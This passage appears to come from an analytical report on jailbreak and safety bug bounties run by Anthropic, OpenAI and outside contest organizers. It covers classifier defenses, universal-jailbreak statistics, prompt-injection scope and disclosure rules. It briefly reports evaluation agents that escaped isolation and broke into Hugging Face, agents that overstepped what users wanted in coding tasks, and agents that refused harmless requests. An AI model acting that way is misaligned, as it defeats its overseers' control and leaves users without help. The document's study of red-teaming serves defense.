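The invited test is good evidence that universal jailbreaks of the prototype were not easy to find. According to Anthropic, almost anyone could get and use a universal jailbreak when the company first made the ASL-3 commitment. If that had still been true, 183 people with a financial incentive and an average of 26 hours each would almost certainly have found one.

The failure of all 183 participants to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that nobody could find one. If one person in 200 with their skills could succeed in the time they had, the chance that all 183 would fail is 0.995¹⁸³, or about 40 percent. If 1,000 equally capable people then attacked the released product, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. One success may be enough, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can publish it. By the usual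 95 percent standard, the result rules out only success rates above about 1.6 percent per person.

One of the 339 participants in the public demonstration found a universal jailbreak, a success rate of about 0.3 percent. This doesn't show that the demonstration's classifiers were weaker than the prototype. If the invited participants who tested the prototype had succeeded at the same rate, there would have been a 58 percent chance that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The comparison is rough because the questions and the participants differed.

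These calculations assume that everyone who finds a jailbreak reports it, but someone might keep a working method private, sell it, or refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement. The result also depends on the definition of success. Participants in the invited test found no universal jailbreak, but they did extract some harmful information.

### The next generation of classifiers

In January 2026 Anthropic described a cheaper and more accurate system. A simple check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, 87 percent fewer than the original system, and added about 1 percent to computing costs.

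Testers in the bounty program tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, explains that an answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. When counting attempts, the researchers excluded anyone whose requests the classifiers refused 5 percent of the time or less, because some people might have been using their free access for other things.

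In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The lack of a universal jailbreak is only weak evidence that the new system is stronger, because finding one in the public demonstration took about 3,700 hours. If the new system were no stronger and testers found universal jailbreaks at the same average rate, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63 percent of the time.

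The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is better evidence. It was one in 198,000 attempts, the lowest Anthropic had measured for any of its designs. In human testing, checking questions and answers together had also cut successful attacks by more than half. The low refusal rate also matters because it means the new system did not get its results by refusing ordinary users' requests, as the prototype partly had.

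### Rules of the continuing program

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the rules as of March 16, 2026. The program has no end date and accepts applications continuously. Accepted applicants join through HackerOne and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They receive a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced released model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version.

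Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. In May 2025 the range was $1,500 to $26,000, and Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to earn the maximum would make $520 an hour. At the current maximum, the same tester would make $700 an hour, but only people who succeed earn this. The average of $15 an hour in the public demonstration is probably a better guide to a typical participant's earnings.

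Participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal the questions, the details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may keep, use and publish whatever participants submit.

Of the three sample reports in the previous section, the one about a jailbreak that yields dangerous instructions could now earn a large reward if the instructions concern biological threats and the method works on most of the questions. The report on the biased hiring assistant would earn nothing under this program or Anthropic's security bounty.

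### Jailbreaks for cyberattacks

Anthropic added a program for cybersecurity in July 2026, after an outside report led it to suspend a new model. It had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the classifiers and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of the report, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model on June 12. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, the day after the government lifted the restrictions.

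Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger. In the company's own tests, weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic also said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though this evidently did not reassure the government. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, is harsher, noting that people had bypassed the restriction almost immediately. Both accounts can be true, since a model can resist universal jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to many narrow ones.

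The new HackerOne program invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on El lado del mal, security specialist Chema Alonso welcomed it as a major change from programs that treat jailbreaks as unimportant. Alonso called it a bug bounty, though Anthropic did not mention payment in either announcement.

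Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating these jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall rating of 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but every security scanner can now detect the flaw, so the same output would get a 0. Anthropic may raise a rating if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but may not lower it.

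The scale is a serious attempt at a problem that the 2020 proposal left open and that Google gave as a reason for excluding jailbreaks, but it would be a poor basis for setting rewards. A method scores zero for how easily attackers could obtain it if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets full marks if it is already public. That is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but a bounty that followed the scale would pay less for private reports, which bounties are supposed to encourage.

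### Objections to the jailbreak bounties

The most obvious limitation is that the main bounty now covers only biology, whereas Anthropic's original invitation-only program paid for safety problems in general. The company reasons that universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas could do the most damage, and that a clear target makes reports easier to judge. The choice is defensible for a program meant to support one commitment, but it leaves out bias and nearly everything else outsiders would look for under the 2020 proposal. OpenAI similarly runs private campaigns on particular risk areas such as biology, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

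Anthropic also still chooses who may take part. In 2024 it said that starting with invitations would let it refine its procedures and give timely feedback, and that it planned to open the program more widely later. Anyone may apply to the biology bounty, but Anthropic has not opened it to all, apart from the week-long demonstration. The concern about feedback is reasonable, since Twitter's team had to rush to grade about 30 entries. Still, the automated grader in the public demonstration gave feedback to hundreds of people, and it was the open test that produced a universal jailbreak.

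Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks than for ordinary security flaws, which are usually harmless once fixed. A published jailbreak might still work with small changes, or on another company's model. Anthropic evidently regards jailbreaks as a special case, since its security policy supports researchers' right to publish flaws in its software if they coordinate the timing. The risk of reuse is a reason to keep the methods secret, but Anthropic could regularly publish the results without helping attackers, including how many people took part, how many jailbreaks it paid for and how long each took to fix.

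Anthropic grades attacks on its own safeguards. The program's rules leave the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion," and the choice of criteria can change how many universal jailbreaks it reports. In the public demonstration, four entrants got answers to every question, but Anthropic counted only one universal jailbreak. It had published its criteria, and it still paid the other three entrants. It also disclosed that its automated grader, a version of Claude, had refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent on one question. It estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26 percent of results.

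This is more open than most bounties, but it depends on Anthropic volunteering the information. Some outsiders have also run checks. The UK AI Safety Institute and two private firms tested other versions of the prototype, and US government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards. None of them decides what the bounty pays for or what Anthropic publishes about it.

Outsiders also have little way to check whether Anthropic's fixes work. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a complaint from a security researcher who had reported two Claude jailbreaks. Anthropic marked both as resolved, but the researcher said that one still worked months later with the same prompts and that the company did not answer further reports. This is one person's claim, and it is unclear whether the jailbreak would have qualified for a bounty. A member of Anthropic's bounty program who found the same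 problem would need the company's permission to describe the jailbreak in public.

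## OpenAI's biology and safety bounties

In July 2025, two years after excluding jailbreaks from its security bounty, OpenAI began offering biology bounties. These pay selected testers for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a fixed set of forbidden questions. In March 2026 the company added a public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks and mainly covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web or managing email for a user.

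### The biology bounties

The earliest of these bounties tested ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to whoever first found a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. Testers had to start from a new chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

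OpenAI invited biology red-teamers it had already vetted and considered applications from other people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants had twelve days to send their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. Those accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications with OpenAI.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered nearly the same terms in September. It also required the winning prompt to work "without prompting moderation," which presumably means without triggering the automated checks around the model.

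In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) gave testers five biology questions and dropped the $10,000 prize. The bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding agent, so a jailbreak that worked only in ordinary ChatGPT would not qualify.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned this bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the main reward to $50,000. It also extended the bounty to GPT-5.6, which it released that day, and made GPT-5.6 the only model in scope after July 27.

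| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Continuing program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 17, 2025 | September 5, 2025 | April 23, 2026 | July 9, 2026 |
| Questions | 10, biology and chemistry | 10, biology and chemistry | 5, biology | A preset biology test, number not announced |
| Universal jailbreak | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, then $50,000 from July | $50,000 |
| All answers, several prompts | $10,000 | $10,000 | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |
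| Applications | July 17 to 29 | August 25 to September 15 | April 23 to June 22 | Continuous |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Halving the number of questions probably made the test easier by less than it might appear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, states that the company's monitoring caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set. If each of five questions had an independent 5.2 percent chance of getting through, all five would do so about once in 2.6 million attempts. But the chances are not independent. A universal jailbreak succeeds by exploiting a weakness that the questions share, so someone who can get five answers with one prompt has a good chance of getting ten. Extra questions still add some work, as they did in Anthropic's public demonstration.

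The requirement for a single prompt is harder to defend. An attacker can use a different prompt for every step, and the $10,000 prize covered this case. OpenAI assumes in its threat model that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help with many steps, and that frequent refusals or account bans would hinder them. A team with a working prompt for each question would have overcome much of that obstacle. Since April 2026, such a team has been eligible only for a discretionary award.

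Paying only the first finder also makes the work a gamble. OpenAI has not announced how many people it accepts, but if there were 50 equally skilled testers and an even chance that one of them would succeed, each could expect $250 on average from a $25,000 prize. Someone who spent 50 hours, the average for the successful entrants in Anthropic's demonstration, would earn an expected $5 an hour, or $10 with the new $50,000 prize. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so testers can still earn a bounty after someone else succeeds. In its July announcement, OpenAI offers the $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer says that only the first counts, but it doesn't promise to pay for more than one.

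### No published results

OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from its biology bounties. The announcements don't give the number of participants, and the safeguards sections of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards don't indicate whether anyone won.

Probably nobody had claimed the GPT-5.5 prize by July 9. Under the rules, the first person to succeed would receive $25,000, but OpenAI raised the reward for the same model eleven weeks later, in July. It would have had little reason to do this if someone had already won, unless it had also decided to pay more than one winner.

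Even a confirmed lack of winners would be hard to interpret without knowing how many testers took part and how many hours they spent. Anthropic published both figures for its invited test.

OpenAI says that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that it wants an attacker to need "considerable time and effort" to find one. A bounty is a good way to measure that effort, so it is especially unhelpful that OpenAI has kept the results secret.

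OpenAI has published more about its other tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that persistent expert red-teamers could get the model itself to fail on biology. A separate safety classifier recognized the most serious jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked all the severe ones that OpenAI had verified. For GPT-5.6, four private organizations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before release. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

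Unlike ordinary users, the private testers hired for GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block an answer and see the classifiers' decisions as they were made. OpenAI says this let them look for weak points far more systematically than they could have through the normal product. It does not promise such access in its bounty announcements. Bounties are therefore a more realistic test of what an outsider could do, but the hired testers are more likely to find any weak points that exist.

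The most worrying results concerned cyberattacks, which the biology bounties don't cover. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. It found more in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The institute's testers had special access to GPT-5.6's safeguards, so these times probably understate how long an ordinary attacker would need.

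OpenAI's cyber safeguards also seem weaker, based on its own figures. The same monitoring caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cyber cases, though the two test sets may not be equally difficult. OpenAI offers a large public prize for jailbreaks only in biology, where its safeguards seem stronger. It may have good reasons to start there, such as the number of people a biological weapon could kill. But Anthropic opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks in the same month that OpenAI doubled its biology reward, and OpenAI has not announced an equivalent.

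The GPT-5.5 system card, as quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT 5.5*, describes a "public bug bounty program" for "selected (via invitation and application) researchers." The word "public" overstates how open the program is, because the public could apply but only people OpenAI accepted could take part.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for problems that could cause real harm even though they are not security vulnerabilities. Bugcrowd hosts both this program and OpenAI's security program. OpenAI's safety and security teams share the triage and can move reports between the programs. OpenAI lists three main areas for the new bounty.

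The largest category covers agents. OpenAI pays for prompt injections that take over a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. A report can also qualify if one of OpenAI's agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's website at scale, or does something else that poses plausible and material harm. The program includes connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking an AI system to other software such as email or file storage. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, Codex and Operator among the products in scope.

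The bounty also covers OpenAI's proprietary information, including model output that reveals confidential details about the model's reasoning. This mainly protects the company, but a leak could also become a safety problem if it helped someone copy a powerful model.

The remaining area is account and platform integrity. Researchers can report ways to bypass controls on automated use, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, or evade a suspension. Flaws that let users access data or features beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty.

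Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI points researchers to its occasional private campaigns instead. For example, it won't pay for getting a model to use rude language or to repeat information that anyone can find with a search engine. Few people would object to leaving these unpaid, but the examples don't help much in deciding whether to pay for a jailbreak that produces dangerous information a search engine can't find.

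OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for flaws outside the listed areas if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." This could in principle cover a serious problem with what a model writes, but a researcher would have to find the problem before knowing whether OpenAI would pay for it.

The detailed conditions are stricter than the announcement suggests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a report must identify a fault in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product. An attacker must be able to abuse the fault to cause material harm, and there must be clear steps to address it. Researchers may attack only their own test accounts. SecurityWeek adds that the top payment of $7,500 is for reports that identify a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend a remedy, and that OpenAI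 decides whether to pay and how much.

In other respects the program follows the rules of the security bounty, under which finders need OpenAI's permission to publish.

### Small payments and a high threshold

The early payments were small. A few days after the launch, Quinn found two rewarded reports on Bugcrowd, with an average payment of $500 (*OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum between late April and early July 2026, counted six rewarded reports. By then, the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum.

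The average reward in those three months equaled the minimum, so every reward must have been $250. Four payments of $250 and two averaging $500 total $2,000, so OpenAI had probably spent less in total than a third of the maximum reward for one report. By comparison, its security bounty had accepted 14 flaws within days of opening in 2023. The essay dates the start of the safety program to July 2025, eight months before the public launch. If OpenAI ran it privately until March, six rewards would be an even weaker result, because the program would have been running for longer.

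The essay's explanation is that OpenAI's systems were probably robust already, though it also considers that too few people may have known about the program or that OpenAI may have been defining valid reports narrowly to save money. OpenAI's own tests cast some doubt on the first explanation. GPT-5.4, which people were using in ChatGPT shortly before GPT-5.5 came out in April, scored 0.697 out of 1 for resisting malicious instructions planted in search results and other tool output. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.910. A model can fail such a test and still be safe in a finished product that asks the user to approve risky actions, but the scores suggest there were still injections to find.

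The conditions may explain more. The rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time excludes some attacks that could do a lot of damage. If an attacker sent a planted instruction to 1,000 people and it took over the agent in 10 percent of cases, it would hijack about 100 agents but fail the test. An injection that works 60 percent of the time against an unusual setup with ten users would pass, but hijack only about six.

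A high success rate makes triage easier, but repeated testing could also confirm an attack that succeeds less often. OpenAI partly addresses this in its detailed rules, which allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. OpenAI could have put that exception in the announcement, where researchers would see it before deciding whether to spend a week on such an attack.

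The rules also suit professional researchers better than ordinary users. Someone whose agent leaks private mail after reading a malicious web page has found the kind of attack OpenAI wants to know about, but to qualify for payment, they would have to reproduce it on test accounts and suggest a remedy. The essay recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the amounts paid and the reasons. This would have little downside for OpenAI, provided it left out details of attacks that still work, and would help people decide whether a report was worth writing.

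Human researchers also have to compete with OpenAI's own software. In August 2026 the company added results from GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, to its GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI says GPT-Red is especially good at finding prompt injections. If it finds most of the simple ones, outside researchers will be left with the attacks that take longest to discover, and $7,500 may not be enough to get them to look.

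### What OpenAI paid for in late 2026

Under its 2023 security rules, OpenAI refused to pay for reports about nearly anything a model wrote. It also told researchers not to submit such reports through Bugcrowd, and kept that instruction in its rules until at least November 2025. By late 2026, researchers had several new ways to earn a reward.

| Report | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes a victim's agent leak private mail | Probably payable, as a security effect | Payable, up to $7,500 |
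| An attacker tricks an agent into other harmful actions | Only with a verifiable security effect | Payable if the harm is plausible and material |
| Model output reveals confidential details related to its reasoning | Mostly unpaid | Payable |
| A way to evade an account ban | Doubtful | Payable |
| Universal jailbreak on biology | Unpaid | $50,000, for accepted testers only |
| Universal jailbreak on cyberattacks | Unpaid | No announced bounty |
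| Jailbreak that yields one dangerous answer | Unpaid | Usually unpaid |
| False answers | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| Unfair treatment of a group | Unpaid | Almost certainly unpaid |

The clearest gain is for people who study agents. In 2023 a researcher had to argue that a manipulated response amounted to a security flaw, but now it is enough to show that an attacker can make the agent do material harm. OpenAI's limit for safety reports is half of Google's $15,000 maximum, before bonuses, for an attack that leaks sensitive data from one of its main AI products. A safety report could earn more if OpenAI's staff moved it to the security bounty, so where they place a report can matter more to the finder than how severe the problem is.

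The prize for jailbreaks became much larger, but researchers had few ways to win it. A tester in the biology program who got the model to answer four of the five questions in the GPT-5.5 test might have received a partial award. Someone outside the program who got a single, highly dangerous answer would have to rely on the case-by-case clause.

None of the lists includes bias, and the new program probably wouldn't help. Suppose OpenAI itself offered the hiring assistant from the earlier comparison, and a researcher proved that it was biased against women. The harm would be material, the test reproducible and a partial remedy available, but the detailed rules require a flaw that an attacker can abuse, and this case has no attacker.

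The case-by-case clause is not much better, because it covers harm to users, and in this example the user is the employer. The women who lose jobs may never have used the product. OpenAI could interpret the clause generously and pay anyway, but its published rules give researchers little reason to expect that. Someone who spent weeks measuring the bias would take a larger financial risk than someone looking for a prompt injection.

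### Whether a flaw must still be discrete and fixable

In 2023 OpenAI said that problems with model behavior were not discrete, fixable bugs, and excluded them from its bounty. In 2026 it still required problems to be discrete and fixable, but applied this requirement less consistently.

The public program's written rules follow it closely. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the goal is "to reward for bug fixes" and that it cannot pay for requests for general product improvements. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, OpenAI excludes disallowed content because it considers such issues complex and hard to address with ordinary security fixes. The case-by-case clause uses the word "discrete" again. OpenAI also asks finders to recommend a remedy, which is part of a job its engineers would normally do. This is a considerable burden for someone who can't see how the model or the software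 around it works.

Agents fit the requirement better than chatbots do, which helps explain why the scope grew in that area. Engineers can use ordinary software to limit the damage an agent does, as they can with the prompt injections that Google pays researchers to report.

OpenAI is paying for examples of prompt injection, a problem it hasn't eliminated. GPT-5.6 Sol still fell short of a perfect score on the company's prompt-injection tests.

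The biology bounty departs much further from the requirement. A universal jailbreak has no obvious single fix, and testers don't have to propose one. They only have to pass a preset test, as in Anthropic's program.

OpenAI's later work on jailbreaks also weakens its original argument. The company now says that when people report jailbreaks, it reproduces them, puts protections in place and tests again, which is close to how a security team handles a bug. In one case, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search initially succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but on none after the company changed its safeguards.

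The argument is still partly right. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models," and the UK institute expects to find more. But OpenAI will pay $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, so the lack of a permanent fix can't by itself explain why other serious jailbreaks earn nothing. Cost and expected harm seem to be better explanations. A fixed prize for one difficult test is easy to budget for, while a public offer for every dangerous answer could bring thousands of reports.

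### After the agent incidents of summer 2026

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organization METR described the incident in an August report. A bounty on released products could hardly have prevented the break-in, because outsiders had no access to the evaluation.

In this incident, the agents caused harm without an outside attacker directing them, and it is unclear whether the Safety Bug Bounty covers such cases. According to its announcement, OpenAI accepts reports of an agent that "performs some potentially harmful action," and the forum essay's summary of the rules includes agents that act without the user's proper understanding or confirmation. Both descriptions seem to cover an agent that causes harm on its own. But ITPro reported that an attacker must be able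 to abuse the flaw, which would exclude such cases.

This uncertainty also affects ordinary products. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted in coding tasks, though it still did so rarely. A programmer whose agent deleted files without permission would have useful evidence but couldn't tell from these rules whether reporting it would earn a reward.

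There is little sign that OpenAI changed its safety bounties in response. At the end of October, the biology program's public page still showed the July announcement, which listed GPT-5.6 as the newest model in scope, although OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI may have added Astra without announcing it publicly, since it had promised to inform participating researchers of changes. In a September safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and "internal and external jailbreak testing." The external testing could include the bounty.

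OpenAI described stricter isolation for its internal work on Astra and monitoring of everything the model does there, including its reasoning. Help Net Security reports the November increase in bounty payments only for the security program, and says OpenAI also applied the new rates to awards from the previous 30 days. It mentions no increase in the $7,500 limit for safety reports.

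## Prize contests run by outside organizers on companies' models

Companies have also given money or models to contests in which an outside organizer recruits the testers, sets the tasks and awards the prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the main series on a platform called the Arena, with prize money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Entrants earn money for jailbreaks and other faults in model behavior that these companies' security bounties exclude. 0DIN, a program of the software company Mozilla, pays for flaws in other companies' models whether or not the developers take part.

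### Who controls the program

| | Company's own bounty | Gray Swan's Arena | Mozilla's 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the scope | The company | Gray Swan, with help from sponsors | 0DIN |
| Judges reports | The company, often with a platform | Mostly software; government experts heard appeals in a 2025 contest | 0DIN |
| Pays | The company | Mainly the sponsors | 0DIN |
| Receives the findings | The company | Gray Swan, which passes them to developers and government institutes | 0DIN, then the developer if it asks |
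| Controls publication | Usually the company | Gray Swan, for overall results | 0DIN |

A company that runs its own bounty usually decides what a report is worth after reading it. In a contest, the organizer announces the tasks and prize money beforehand, so a sponsor can't avoid paying for an embarrassing result. But sponsoring a contest is a smaller commitment because it can end when the contest does, while a standing bounty accepts reports of flaws from anyone all year.

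OpenAI's $500,000 contest to test the safety of its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B is harder to classify. It ran on Kaggle, a data science platform, but OpenAI was the host, so it was closer to Twitter's bias contest than to the Arena. More than 600 teams entered, according to Holistic AI, a company among the ten winners.

### The DEF CON event of 2023

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON tried to make eight developers' language models misbehave. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organized the event with White House support. The developers were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. In a White House post, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it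 the first public red-teaming event of its kind.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models on 21 topics. These figures come from the summary of the organizers' report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints. The organizers sorted the tasks into factual errors, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. They based the exercise on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so their definition of harm came from a public document rather than the companies.

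Participants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses* gives the success rates for several tasks:

| What participants tried to get | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Faulty math | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise the majority | 40% |
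| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

Participants were trying to cause these mistakes and chose which attempts to submit, so the rates don't show how often the chatbots made them in ordinary use. The bias results suggest that the chatbots were fairly good at avoiding open insults. These results provide little evidence about subtler discrimination, such as a hiring assistant that ranks women slightly lower.

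The organizers also warned that ordinary users could get biased answers by accident. This is a good reason to pay for bias reports that involve no attacker, which most company bounty programs would reject.

The organizers expected to present the data in September 2023, according to SoS-VO's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023). Their report came out on April 3, 2024, almost eight months after the event. By then several of the companies had released newer models. The organizers published both the conversations and the totals, which OpenAI has not done for its biology bounties.

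However, the published conversations do not identify the company behind each answer. Comparing the companies would have been difficult anyway, since some supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied finished systems with extra safeguards. Anonymity probably made it easier to get eight competitors to take part, but it also kept readers from pressing any one of them to fix its model. Employees of Google and Cohere co-wrote the report, and the participating companies saw it before publication. The organizers said they did the analysis independently.

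Only the winners received a prize, an NVIDIA graphics processor, so the event was closer to volunteer red teaming than to a bounty. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) adds that the event covered only text, and that Humane Intelligence's researchers did not consider public red teaming a substitute for other measures.

The 2024 event at DEF CON paid cash and followed the 2020 proposal more closely, although it tested a single open model, OLMo. The organizers wrote deliberately unachievable claims into the model's documentation and challenged visitors to disprove them. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available, or about $37 per report. The organizers had invented the claims, whereas Brundage and colleagues had in mind claims made by developers, and no company lost anything when participants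 disproved them.

Public exercises without a bounty continued elsewhere. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one in Singapore on bias across nine countries and languages.

### Gray Swan's Arena

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Gray Swan in 2023. Its first contest, in autumn 2024, offered $40,000 for jailbreaks of 25 models and drew 631 entrants. Later contests tested AI agents, and the company published detailed results for two of them.

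| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the spring contest. Entrants tried to get agents to break rules, such as by leaking private data or making forbidden transactions in a simulated environment. Some of the models were not yet public. Gray Swan hid the models' names and threatened to disqualify anyone who tried to identify them. Software judged each attack immediately, and entrants could appeal to experts from the UK institute and its US counterpart. In Anthropic's public demonstration, by comparison, the company's own model did the grading.

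According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half the prize money went to the entrants who broke the most combinations of model and task, and another $45,000 was to be shared in proportion to successes. Each combination counted once per entrant, even if others had also broken it, so Gray Swan did not have to decide whether two jailbreaks were really the same. The need to make that judgment was one of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty. The drawback of Gray Swan's approach is that the main rankings did not account for severity, so a leaked medical record counted for no more than copyrighted text.

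The contest also set aside $10,000 for examples of the opposite fault, agents refusing harmless requests.

Entrants in the spring contest got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behavior at least once, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In the late 2025 contest, entrants had to make an attack work and also hide it from the agent's user. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. NIST, the US standards agency, noted that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

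Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, caution that entrants knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker usually would. A few skilled people had a large effect on the results, and entrants did not spread their effort evenly. The ranking is therefore rough, though a seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models is unlikely to be due to chance.

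The contests are cheap for sponsors. Prize money came to about $86 per participant in both contests, and to less than $3 per successful attack in the spring contest. By June 2025, Gray Swan had paid testers more than $370,000 and hired over ten of them as contractors (Gray Swan, 2025). Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer named Bettridge, who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. For most entrants, the contests can only be a hobby or a way into the profession.

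### Who gets the attacks, and how independent Gray Swan is

Developers receive much more data from the Arena than the public does. After the late 2025 contest, each partner company received the full attack data on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American institutes received all the data. The public got the aggregate results, the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but on no closed one. This seems a reasonable compromise, because publishing thousands of working attacks would help criminals. The Arena also allows more openness than most company bounties. Entrants in the spring contest had to keep their attacks private only until 30 days after it ended, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's testers need permission to publish.

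In the spring rules, Gray Swan told entrants that it did not train its defenses on their attacks. Forbes BiH later reported that the company uses Arena data to train both Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers. The policy may have changed in between, but entrants had a reason to care because Gray Swan sells these products.

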